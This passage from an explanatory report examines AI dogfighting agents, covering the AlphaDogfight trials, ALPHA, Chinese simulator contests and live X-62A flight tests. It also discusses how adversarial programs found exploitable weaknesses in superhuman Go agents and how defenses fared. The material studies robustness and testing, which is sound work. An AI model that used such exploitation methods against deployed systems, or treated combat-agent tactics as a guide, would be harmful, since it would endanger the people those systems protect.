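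The Lockheed agent's match against a pilot supports the same reading. The agent tended to break off at around 800 feet when it fought Falco, yet it beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0. Pope and colleagues describe it as taking aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, and exploiting mistakes that gave up the control zone. At least in this simulator, an agent evidently did not need to keep attacking for the last few hundred feet, as Falco did, to beat a human.

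In the final between the two agents, those last few hundred feet may have decided the outcome. Bell credited Falco's better aim, although Pope and colleagues counted 7 percent more hits for their own agent. The damage rate was zero at 3,000 feet, 0.88 per second at 800 feet and 1 per second at 500 feet. If an agent's time on target is spread evenly over the approach, it averages 0.44 when it breaks off at 800 feet and 0.50 when it stays until 500. With 7 percent more time on target, the cautious agent would do

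1.07 × 0.44 / 0.50 ≈ 0.94

times as much damage as the persistent one. It would lose narrowly, and the winner would have about 6 percent of its health left. Pope and colleagues describe just this kind of ending in most of the fights.

The calculation assumes that every hit represents the same amount of time on target. If each separate moment on target counted as one hit, however brief, an aircraft whose nose kept slipping off the target and back on would score many short hits, and Bell's explanation could still be right.

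Taking risks was not enough to win. When the Lockheed team compared its own policies, the aggressive shooter did better from offensive starts, but the policy that sought the control zone did better from neutral ones. The comparison is imperfect because the shooter had practiced mainly with one aircraft already in the other's gun range. The team suggested using its agent, which had a more careful style, as a wingman in situations "where self-preservation is paramount" and nose-to-nose attacks are not an option.

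Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies autonomous systems, gave a third explanation on the day of the match. She wrote that whoever can fly longest at the aircraft's limits wins a dogfight, so humans had no chance. That may well hold for long turning fights, but most of Falco's fights ended too early to test it.

### ALPHA: a careful agent with a borrowed tactic

Four years before the trials, a program called ALPHA beat an experienced officer in simulated combat, and it fought quite differently. The company Psibernetix built it with the Air Force Research Laboratory to control several aircraft at once in combat beyond visual range, where the two sides fire missiles at opponents they can detect only with sensors. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes a mission in which ALPHA controlled four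 "red" fighters against two "blue" ones, which had longer-range missiles and the support of a radar aircraft.

ALPHA chooses its actions with if-then rules that use graded categories such as "far away" and "very threatening". A training program creates many versions of the rules, scores each one in simulated missions and builds the next generation from the results. People can read the finished rules, so ALPHA is far easier to interpret than a neural network like the Lockheed agent's.

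In one of its tactics, the two outer red fighters climb and approach from opposite sides while the middle pair hangs back. One of the outer fighters then fires a missile as a decoy, not expecting it to hit. Blue has to turn away to survive, which takes it toward the other outer fighter, and that fighter fires two more missiles. The second fighter's launch computer rates these shots as easy to evade because it doesn't account for the first missile having cut off blue's best escape route. If the decoy comes too early, blue can escape another way, and if it comes too late, the fighter that fired it is already too deep in blue's missile range to turn back.

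Colonel Gene Lee, a retired instructor in adversary tactics, tested ALPHA by taking control of the blue side. He had easily beaten the laboratory's previous program, but he never scored a kill against the mature version of ALPHA, which shot him down every time after long engagements. He called it the "most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen.

The word "credible" hardly fits a tactic that no pilot would use. A pincer is an old idea, and Lee had helped put such ideas into the program, so ALPHA did not discover its methods alone. Its first version held its own against a blue team controlled by another version of ALPHA, but both sides often suffered heavy losses. Psibernetix and Lee then worked out tactics together to exploit red's numbers and blue's mistakes.

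The tactics were also cautious, and the scoring used in training encouraged this. ALPHA continually estimated the threat to each of its aircraft, from 0 to 100 percent, and the training program kept subtracting this figure from the score. A version that won after several near misses therefore scored lower than one that won without ever coming within blue's reach. The scoring in Falco's contest had no such penalty. Despite this emphasis on caution in ALPHA's training, its designers imagined that the aircraft it controlled would take on the risky jobs in a mixed squadron and leave safer ones to the pilots.

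The evidence for ALPHA's strength is thin. Lee is one of the paper's six authors, and Ernest and Cohen don't say how many fights took place and call their findings preliminary. They also say that human opponents had only modest control over the two blue aircraft through the interface Psibernetix built for them. If Lee used that interface, it may have caused some of his defeats.

### Chinese contests

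Chinese pilots have also been fighting AI opponents in simulators. On June 12, 2021, the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, reported on Fang Guoyu, an experienced pilot who had won an air combat assessment. According to Tate's summary of the report in *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, Fang won at first, but the AI became progressively harder to beat because it learned from experience. The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* reports that Fang once won narrowly with a tactic he had worked out, and the AI used the same tactic to defeat him in the next session.

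If the story is accurate, the system won with a tactic that was new to it but that the pilot already knew well. The system also kept learning between sessions, which Falco could not do during its match. That might make it harder to prepare for than an opponent with a strange but fixed style. Fang's commander praised the system's flight control and "errorless tactical decisions" and did not mention unusual risks. All of this comes from state media reports that give no scores and describe neither the software nor the tactic.

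In 2023, Chinese military researchers described a close-range dogfight between two real drones, one flown by an AI and the other remotely by a human. Chen writes in *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* that the AI kept its human opponent at a disadvantage throughout. The fight lasted about 90 seconds, according to Futurism. The researchers credited the AI's "superior calculation ability", which they said let it predict how the fight would develop. They did not credit a new or reckless maneuver. As in the AlphaDogfight match, the human had no reason to fear for his life.

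A later Chinese study addresses how to obtain the kind of information that Falco was simply given. The Star's *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win* (2025) reports that engineers at an institute of Norinco, the country's largest arms supplier, wanted to anticipate sudden maneuvers by human pilots. Existing systems extrapolate an opponent's path and struggle when the pilot changes course abruptly. The engineers instead used a modified image-recognition model and focused on the physical mechanics of the enemy aircraft.

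### Combat beyond visual range

In *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023) expected self-play to generate tactics "never seen before" in longer-range combat as well, and they planned to have real pilots fight the agent. The agent was to choose from six standard actions, such as patrolling, engaging a target, breaking away from a missile and firing, so any novelty would have had to come from the order and timing of moves that pilots already know.

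Their results so far are more conventional. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, the same group trained agents to fly F-16s in pairs against other pairs, which started 20 to 60 nautical miles away and flew toward them. Fighter pilots from the Brazilian Air Force watched recordings of the best agents and recognized mutual support, coordinated maneuvers and adaptive targeting from their own training. The agents had learned this behavior without being programmed to cooperate.

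This is weak evidence that self-taught agents stay close to human practice. The pilots judged recordings by eye and did not fight the agents. The agents' opponents followed fixed rules and did not adapt, and the group still lists self-play as future work. The 2023 prediction therefore remains untested.

The design also allowed little risky flying. All aircraft stayed at one altitude and held each command for about five seconds. The learned policy handled only the engagement, while conventional software avoided collisions and reacted to threats. The reward gave agents no reason to fly head-on either. Its main term was highest when the agents pointed at their opponents and the opponents pointed away, and two aircraft flying nose to nose earned zero.

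More such experiments are likely because the tools are now easy to get. *BVR Sim* is open-source and supports models of the F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22 with different weapons and sensors. Its developers used their training runs to check that the simulator works with standard algorithms for teams of agents. Testing whether an agent has discovered something new would require training it against opponents that adapt, then having it fight pilots who had no part in its design.

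## Theory and experiment: can a human opponent predict a trained agent?

A defender with an attacker behind him has to turn, and if the attacker knows which way, he can aim there in advance. This gives any pilot, human or AI, a reason to be unpredictable.

### Why a good fighter randomizes

Suppose that the defender can turn left or right, and that the attacker must commit to a guess before he sees the turn. The defender turns less well to the left, perhaps because of damage to one wing. The attacker's chance of a hit depends on both choices:

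| | Defender turns left | Defender turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker guesses left | 0.8 | 0 |
| Attacker guesses right | 0 | 0.4 |

A defender who always turns right will soon face an attacker who always guesses right and hits 40 percent of the time. He can do better by sometimes using his weaker turn. If he turns left with probability q, an attacker who guesses left hits with probability 0.8q, and one who guesses right hits with probability 0.4(1 − q). The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal:

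0.8q = 0.4(1 − q), which gives q = 1/3

The attacker then hits with probability 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.27, whatever he guesses.

The defender loses nothing if the attacker knows this proportion, as long as the attacker can't predict the next turn. He therefore has to choose each turn at random. If he turned left on exactly every third pass, an attacker who spotted the pattern would hit 53 percent of the time on average, twice as often as if he randomized in the right proportion. The proportion matters too. If the defender chose by tossing a fair coin, the attacker could guess left every time and hit 40 percent of the time, the same rate as if the defender always turned right.

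Training often builds some randomness into an agent, but not necessarily in the right proportions. Pope and colleagues trained their Lockheed Martin agent with a method that maximizes the sum over a fight of

r + αH

where r is the reward at each step, H is the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices) and α sets how much entropy counts. The purpose is to make the agent try more things during training, not to make it hard to guess. In the example, an attacker who guesses left a third of the time makes both turns equally dangerous. The entropy term would then push the agent toward an even split, which the attacker could exploit by always guessing left.

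Developers commonly turn off an agent's randomness after training, so that it always takes its preferred action. The Lockheed team probably did this, since they treated different results from identical fights as a fault to fix.

Falco's predictable opening is consistent with the theory. Randomizing helps only if an opponent who predicts the attack can counter it. Banger could do little against Falco's attack even when he expected it, so varying it would have gained Falco little.

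### Predicting the winner but not the moves

An observer may be able to predict the result of a game without being able to predict a player's moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made this point in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He could expect the chess champion Garry Kasparov to win a game without knowing how Kasparov would do it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport may not know which way the friend will turn at any given corner, but he knows they will end up at the airport.

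*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge and illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You would be equally unsure of either program's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that surprises you is probably a mistake if RandomBlue made it, but probably better than any move you had seen if Deep Blue did.

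Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, is a good example of the second kind of surprise. The move went against centuries of human practice and, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), opened up new strategies for people who play and study the game.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. A superintelligence is defined as a system smarter than any human. He argues that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

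The proof does not carry over well to a dogfighting agent, because a pilot may be able to predict a maneuver without being able to fly it. Anyone who knows Deep Blue's next move can play it, but a pilot who knows that Falco will hold its nose within one degree of his aircraft cannot necessarily fly that precisely himself.

A frozen policy can also be copied. An engineer with a copy of Falco could feed it a situation and read off its next command without knowing how to fly. Yampolskiy cites the mathematician Stephen Wolfram's view that nobody can predict a complex program's behavior without running it, but a tester with a copy can run it.

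Opponents don't need precise predictions either. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance, and even a small bias can help an opponent. If the defender in the guessing game turned left 40 percent of the time instead of 33, an attacker who noticed would hit 32 percent of the time instead of 27.

An agent like Falco is still not easy to predict. *Vingean uncertainty* allows an exception for very simple, closed domains in which people already know the best play. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office behind the trials, called dogfighting "a closed-world problem", according to Aviation Week, but it is not simple, and nobody knows the best play. Yampolskiy adds that a narrow program may be unpredictable without being smarter than people, because it may search possibilities that they find hard to handle.

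### When an exact copy predicts the wrong winner

Running a copy of an agent can predict what it will do only if the copy behaves exactly like the original. Copies of the Lockheed agent did not, because differences of about one part in a million between processors could reverse the result of a fight.

Such small differences can matter because each command slightly changes the aircraft's position, which is part of the input for the next command. Pinball is an extreme example of how errors can grow. According to the research group AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. At that rate, an error of one part in a million would become that large after nine bounces. A dogfight is presumably less sensitive than pinball, but errors have many more chances to grow.

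The team's fix, truncation, kept six decimal places of each input and two of each command. If one processor computes a stick command of 0.4271834 and the other 0.4271844, both now send 0.42. The agent does not seem to have suffered. In 300 test fights, the last version without truncation won 111 more than it lost, and the two versions with truncation throughout won 116 and 134 more than they lost. (The designers had also trained these versions separately, so the improvement may have had other causes.)

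Truncation can't remove the problem entirely. Two numbers on either side of a cutoff, such as 0.4299999 and 0.4300001, become 0.42 and 0.43, which makes the difference between them much larger. If the raw outputs differ by a millionth, this should happen to about one number in 10,000. The agent sends four commands 50 times a second, so it should happen about once every 50 seconds. It usually wouldn't happen in a fight that ends after one pass, but it almost certainly would in one that lasts the full five minutes.

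This matters much more to an engineer trying to replay a fight than to a pilot in one. No pilot can measure an opponent's position to one part in a million, and the Lockheed agent presumably kept its general style on either processor. A pilot looks for recurring habits and weaknesses, and some agents have had them.

### Banger's fifth fight

Banger quickly lost the first four fights. "The standard things we do as fighter pilots aren't working," he said during the match, according to The Daily Beast's *Inside the Wild Finale of DARPA's Simulated Drone Dogfights*. In the fifth he changed tactics, using high-g turns to get away from Falco, as Sandboxx News describes, and taking the fight down to the hard deck.

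This was a sensible place to look for a weakness. Ben Bell told Aviation Week that in the earlier trials, Heron's agents had been "hard-decking almost 50% of the time in defensive situations". An opponent who put one on the defensive near the minimum altitude had a nearly even chance of winning without hitting it. Heron had spent the months before the final trying to eliminate these crashes. Bell thought Banger was trying to exploit this weakness, and he was relieved when Falco stayed above the deck. The fight lasted longer than the others, but Banger still lost.

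Banger's plan would have had a much better chance against the January version of the agent, before it changed. Anyone who studies an enemy's software faces the same problem, because one update can remove a weakness that took months to find. The match is also poor evidence that humans could not have learned to beat the August version, because it lasted about ten minutes in total and Banger tried the low-altitude plan once.

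Lieutenant Colonel Justin Mock, an F-16 pilot who watched the early trials, said in an April 2020 video quoted by The Daily Beast that the better agents coped well with predictable opponents and those like the ones they had trained against. But they "struggled with those adversaries that did something even just a little different". One way to address this is to train against varied opponents, as Heron did with 102 of them. The Lockheed team had a similar problem when one opponent kept forcing their agent into the ground, and they concluded that the agent needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics.

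Later work suggests that training against one style of opponent is still risky. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes an agent that learned to fight a scripted opponent and then faced eight variants of it from 400 random starting situations. It came out ahead against all eight, but its performance fell sharply against some of them, depending mostly on whether the opponent had a rule to keep it from flying too low. The agent had apparently learned to exploit that rule, much as Banger hoped to exploit Falco near the ground. If a safety rule always triggers the same response, an enemy can predict that response.

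### How weak programs beat superhuman Go players

The clearest evidence that an opponent can beat a trained agent by learning its habits comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs purely to beat it.

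The method, victim-play, resembles self-play except that the opponent is a frozen copy of KataGo. The new program, called the adversary, learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it has the accurate forecast that a human opponent lacks. It can't see the network's weights, but it can run the network on any position.

One adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training, and won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. After Wang and colleagues blocked this trick, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent when KataGo searched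 ten million positions per move.

These adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they are bad at Go and lose even to amateurs. So even the forecast that the stronger player will win, which seemed safe for Kasparov and Deep Blue, depends on how the opponent plays. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had been adding examples of the ring attack to its training games since December 2022. Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. Lastly, they replaced the type of neural network. KataGo learned to resist the attacks it had trained on, but new adversaries beat all three defenses:

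| Defense | KataGo's search per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 visits | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 visits | 42% |

A visit is one step of KataGo's search, and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. Searching more helped KataGo but did not make it safe from attack. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring that changed its size or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn each one more or less separately.

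In the attack that beat KataGo in 91 percent of games, the program needlessly gave away two stones, apparently playing as if it could recapture at a point where the rules then forbade it to play. A surprising move from a superhuman player can therefore be a mistake.

### Newer tests, and what they mean for air combat

More training usually makes an agent harder to exploit, but not immune. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests this on an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained to beat an early version won about 1.0 units per round, while those trained against later versions won only about 0.25. The opponents could use small networks because a frozen agent's responses are a fixed part of the environment, which makes the problem much simpler.

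*GARIP* (2026) applies a similar test to self-play agents in several games. In one game, a freshly trained opponent won only about 25 percent of games against an agent trained by ordinary self-play. In a connection game on an 11-by-11 board, new opponents won between 89 and 96 percent of games for every training method tested. The agents had probably not learned that game well.

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), in which people played against a frozen agent for two months in the public rankings of an online strategy game. Both players move armies around a grid every half second, at the same time and with a limited view of each other, so the game is more like a dogfight than Go is. The agent led all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 games. The player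 the community considers the best of all time won 67 of 256 games against it.

Every game was on public record, so opponents could study the agent's habits. They evidently found no trick that made it easy to beat. But they were playing for rankings, and none is known to have trained a program against it, the method Wang and colleagues used to find KataGo's weakness. The totals also don't show whether the best players improved with practice. A 26 percent win rate would encourage a human player but not a pilot, who has to survive each attempt.

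Straka and colleagues also mention that an earlier agent for the same game, trained by self-play without extra rewards for intermediate steps, settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The new agent also trained without those rewards, but for longer, and became much stronger. An aggressive style can therefore be a sign that training stopped too early, although nothing in Falco's results directly suggests that this happened to Falco.

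An enemy who wanted to exploit a combat aircraft's agent the way Wang and colleagues exploited KataGo would need a current copy of the agent, or enough recent recorded fights to imitate it. He would also need a simulator good enough that the weakness carries over to real aircraft. Attritable aircraft make a copy easier to get because some will come down on enemy territory. A copy may not always be necessary, since the ring attack also worked on Go programs that the adversary had never trained against. But imitation alone may not be enough. The Lockheed team trained against imitations of its rivals' agents and still lost the final 16–4.

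### What a pilot can see

A pilot in a dogfight can see the opposing aircraft but has no copy of the agent flying it. The cue that Major Justin Lee described, small changes in the direction of the aircraft's lift, should work against an agent too. An aircraft turns by rolling until its lift points the right way and then pulling in that direction, so however the agent was trained, its aircraft has to show the direction of its next turn shortly before making it.

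The cue can become unreliable before a human pilot has time to react to it. A pilot takes about a third of a second to react to an enemy's move, according to The Daily Beast. In that time Falco could issue three new commands and the Lockheed agent about 17. But Falco's smoother flying probably made its path over the next second easier to predict than a twitchier agent's.

A pilot fighting a trained agent also loses other cues that help him predict a human opponent. A human tires under g-forces, may lose sight of the other aircraft, and may hesitate before a head-on pass. His training also gives him standard responses that any other fighter pilot knows. Banger even imagined a wingman that could predict his actions with 98 or 99 percent probability. Falco had habits too, but they came from its rewards and training opponents, and a pilot could learn them only by watching it fight.

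Practice should therefore help. In one test, EpiSci, another company from the AlphaDogfight Trials, projected an AI-controlled Chinese J-20 fighter onto the visor of a pilot in a real aircraft. The Batch's *Phantom Menace* reports that EpiSci could limit the agent to behavior useful for training beginners while still letting it react to the pilot's mistakes. A pilot could fight many agents this way without risking a collision, and would become familiar with their tactics.

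It would be fairly easy to measure how well pilots learn to predict an agent. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) used a suitable design, though not for air combat. It showed 25 people the first 20 steps of another person's actions and asked them to predict the next five. A similar study asked people to predict a simple program. Software built for the paper, which represents a player's behavior as a short piece of code, predicted people's next actions about as accurately as humans did. Pilots could watch a recording of a fight, stopped just before the merge, and predict which way each aircraft will turn. Comparing their answers for human and AI opponents would show how much of their skill at predicting humans carries over to AI.

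### Human testers look where humans would go

Banger looked for Falco's weakness where pilots know that mistakes are fatal, and test pilots bring the same experience to their work. That experience helps them find mistakes a person might make, but it is poorly suited to finding mistakes like KataGo's, because no sensible opponent would steer the game into the positions that expose them.

A comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* offers a plausible reason why these weaknesses persist. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the program gets little practice with them. Skilled human opponents rarely create them either, so a tester who plays well may miss the same situations that the training missed. For a dogfighting agent, the equivalent might be an opponent who flies so slowly and erratically that any competent pilot would shoot him down.

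Experts who review an agent's flying face a similar limit. Former pilots judged the Lockheed policies by watching a few recordings, and the team adjusted the rewards in response. Reviewers can catch flying that looks wrong this way, but only in the situations recorded.

Looking inside the agent may help, although current tools depend heavily on what people think to ask. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool that graphs which features of a game influence which others when a trained agent plays. Experts who tried it on a simple strategy game found it useful for inspecting the agent's overall strategy, but experts also had to choose beforehand which features to include, such as the number of units of each type. A similar graph for KataGo would not have revealed the ring weakness unless somebody had thought to include rings.

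Straka and colleagues examined 56 components of their own network and found that most had no clear meaning to a human. One seemed to track the location of the opponent's hidden base. After the two sides had met but before the base came into view, it pointed to the right area 32 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for a random guess. This gives a tester some idea of what the agent has inferred about its opponent, but not of what the agent will do next.

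Automated searches depend less on human habits. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for many different situations in which a trained agent fails, without training a new opponent for each one. A tester could use a similar method to generate starting positions for simulated dogfights, then ask pilots to fly against the agent from the ones where it does worst. DARPA is now testing agents in F-16s under human supervision, but flights are too slow and expensive for such a search, so most of it would have to happen in a simulator.

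Automated searches can also miss weaknesses. According to the comment on the Go work, an adversary tends to find one weakness and then concentrate on it. Tseng and colleagues found the two-stone gift by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. When they trained the same early adversary against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defense, it found another ring attack.

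## Live flight tests: what changed in real aircraft

Searching for an agent's weaknesses in a simulator cannot reveal the simulator's own errors, so engineers also have to fly the agent in a real aircraft and compare the results with the simulation. DARPA and the US Air Force began doing this in December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, using a heavily modified two-seat F-16 called the X-62A VISTA. The aircraft can be programmed to handle like other types, and a recent upgrade had made it suitable for testing AI agents.

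### The first flights

The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, the DARPA program behind the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft first. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, then the program's manager, said the X-62A let the program skip that phase and save a year or more (DARPA, 2023). Four teams flew agents: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI, which had bought Falco's developer, Heron Systems, in 2021. A safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong.

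An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said flying the agents was critical to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". The team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. The official credited this quick turnaround to the X-62A's safety trip system, which takes experimental software off the controls if the aircraft reaches a preset limit.

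Developers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The software was therefore quite different by the last flight, which limits what the 21 flights can prove about either the first version or the final one.

One important change came before the agents fought in the air, because they had learned in simulations with no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Without those rules, an agent could gain by pulling too hard, because a harder turn is tighter. At 500 knots, a nine-g turn has a radius of about 2,500 feet. A 12-g turn would reduce that to about 1,850 feet, a large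 advantage in a turning fight, but the F-16's structure can take only about nine g.

Hefron said the AI consistently beat human pilots in the simulations. If those fights didn't include the structural limits, some of the wins may have depended on turns that would have damaged a real aircraft. This is another case of a hazard missing from the simulation, and engineers noticed it in time.

### Dogfights with crewed F-16s

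In September 2023, the X-62A flew its first AI-controlled dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers started with the agent on the defensive, gradually gave it more offensive tasks, and ended with nose-to-nose engagements. According to Kohler, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2. Both figures are probably the combined closing speed, because Mach 2 is about an F-16's top speed and nobody dogfights that fast. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

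"Nose-to-nose" describes how these engagements begin. The two aircraft fly toward each other, pass and then turn, and neither has to make a head-on gun attack like Falco's. Peacetime rules forbid such an attack at any range where the gun would work, and Flying reported that the AI obeyed all the training rules. The flights therefore tested how an agent handles the merge, but not the tactic that made Falco famous.

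The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights, and Hefron said the same of the earlier flights. This is a good record, but it covers only the pilots' decisions to intervene and would not include a fight that ended because the aircraft reached a preset limit.

Breaking Defense reported that officials withheld the scores, including the ratio of wins to losses, for national security reasons. Valpiani, then a colonel in charge of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said only that the agents "performed well in general". In May 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that some versions were already beating human pilots in the air, but gave no scores. The agents may well have remained as dominant in flight as they had been in the simulator, but nobody can check this from public figures.

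Copp had watched a flight with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in the front seat. For about an hour, the agent flew him at more than 550 miles per hour and up to five g, and came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. Kendall said afterward that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but that humans would always oversee their use. An hour of good flying is little evidence that the AI can be trusted with that decision, because choosing when to fire is a different task from maneuvering.

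Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Copp that "it's all guesswork" until an agent actually flies. The developers put flight data back into the simulator so the agents could learn from it. According to Gray, dogfighting was a hard problem that gave the Air Force a reason to start testing AI in the air, but it was never the end goal.

### Teaching an agent to close in more slowly

*Autonomy for the World*, a case study by Shield AI engineer Chris Graham, is the most detailed public account of how flight changed an agent. In it, Shield AI is reporting on its own product.

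Shield AI's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly strong opponents. Before a flight, the company tested an agent in a detailed simulation and then on real aircraft hardware on the ground. It wanted the agent to win more than 90 percent of the fights it started on the offensive and die in fewer than 10 percent of those it started on the defensive. It also measured gun accuracy and how smoothly the agent used the controls. The published targets do not cover neutral starts, from which Falco launched its head-on attacks.

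In the air, a fight had to stop if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. Pilots call this a knock-it-off. The altitude limit was ten times the hard deck in the AlphaDogfight simulation, and the separation was twice the ordinary minimum between crewed fighters. (Copp's report that the aircraft came "within 1,000 feet" suggests that Kendall's flight either reached this limit or used a smaller one.)

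During early flights, pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, which made the fights difficult to fly. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to range, so that an attacker slows down as it gets closer. The engineers built this rule into the training.

A simplified rule, with invented numbers, shows why this helps. Suppose that an attacker at range d must always be at least T seconds away from the 1,000-foot limit. Its closing speed v must then satisfy

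v ≤ (d − 1,000) / T

If T is 10 seconds, the attacker may close at up to 200 feet per second from 3,000 feet away, but at only 50 feet per second from 1,500 feet. At 200 feet per second, it would go from 1,500 feet to the 1,000-foot limit in two and a half seconds. A slower attacker has more time to aim and is less likely to fly past its target.

Graham does not explain why the agent rushed. Its training discounted later rewards, which may have contributed. The simulated fights may also have let the agent come closer than 1,000 feet without penalty.

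Shield AI reports "immediate improvements in precision and safety" but gives no measurements from before or after the change. The fault is easier to believe than the size of the improvement, because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. If the account is accurate, pilots can notice an agent's aggression in flight, and engineers can reduce it through training with a fairly simple rule. But the rule covers only the approach for a gunshot, so an agent that has learned patience there may still take risks in other situations.

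### Have Remy: dodging simulated missiles

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, Skunk Works, on a project called Have Remy. They trained agents to evade missiles and then flew them in the X-62A. Several participants described the work to Aerospace America.

Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations that varied at random. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the agents had to learn to adapt. An agent that can handle many slightly different simulated aircraft is more likely to handle the real one, provided the real one falls within the range of variation.

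Many developers instead try to make the simulator as realistic as possible because, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* argues, an agent keeps more of what it has learned if the simulator closely matches the real aircraft and its equipment. Have Remy used realism mainly to screen agents, moving the best ones from low-fidelity simulations to medium- and then high-fidelity ones. In the high-fidelity simulations, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the maneuvers they expected to see in flight.

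At least five AI agents took part in half a dozen flights over Edwards Air Force Base in the fall of 2025. A crew of two took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then tried to evade a simulated missile. A run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, and the crew then took back the controls.

Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly behaved as expected. For example, they would roll 180 degrees and pull, or weave to avoid a missile. At times, though, they did something he did not recognize as a traditional way to evade a missile.

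Wang remembered one such case. The agent was turning left, but "instead of banking left and pulling, it banked right and then pushed". The crew floated out of their seats as the aircraft made a wide outside turn and then dived.

When the agent rolled right, the aircraft's belly faced left. Pushing the stick forward then moved the aircraft toward its belly, which also turned it left but produced negative g. Negative g lifts the crew out of their seats and sends blood to their heads, and both people and fighter airframes tolerate much less of it than positive g. An agent doesn't feel these effects, so it has little reason to avoid such a turn unless its training penalizes negative g.

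This turn also makes bank angle, the best cue pilots have for predicting an opponent's turn, less reliable. A pilot who saw the aircraft bank right would expect it to turn right, and would aim on the wrong side. If an agent pushes as readily as it pulls, its bank angle only tells an opponent that it might turn in either of two opposite directions. Even a small chance of a push could make a defender harder to hit, for the same reason that the defender in the guessing game should sometimes use his weaker turn.

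None of this shows that the maneuver was good. Wang did not say whether it beat the missile, and a strange move can be a mistake, like the two stones that KataGo gave away. Have Remy was designed to test whether agents trained this way could transfer to a real aircraft, not whether their maneuvers were good, and in some of its scenarios no maneuver could have escaped the missile. Wang, Wu and Lockheed Martin's Matthew Beard agreed that the agents could transfer.

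If the agents did fly the same way in simulation and in flight, the policy caused the odd turn, not the move to a real aircraft. Enough simulator runs should then have revealed it beforehand.

### An agent that flew past the end of its training

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* describes an agent for small drones that learned in simulation to intercept another aircraft. In the first flight tests, the interceptor unexpectedly had trouble keeping a real moving target in view. The researchers could not tell whether the agent or the camera had caused a miss, so they switched to virtual targets, which existed only in software.

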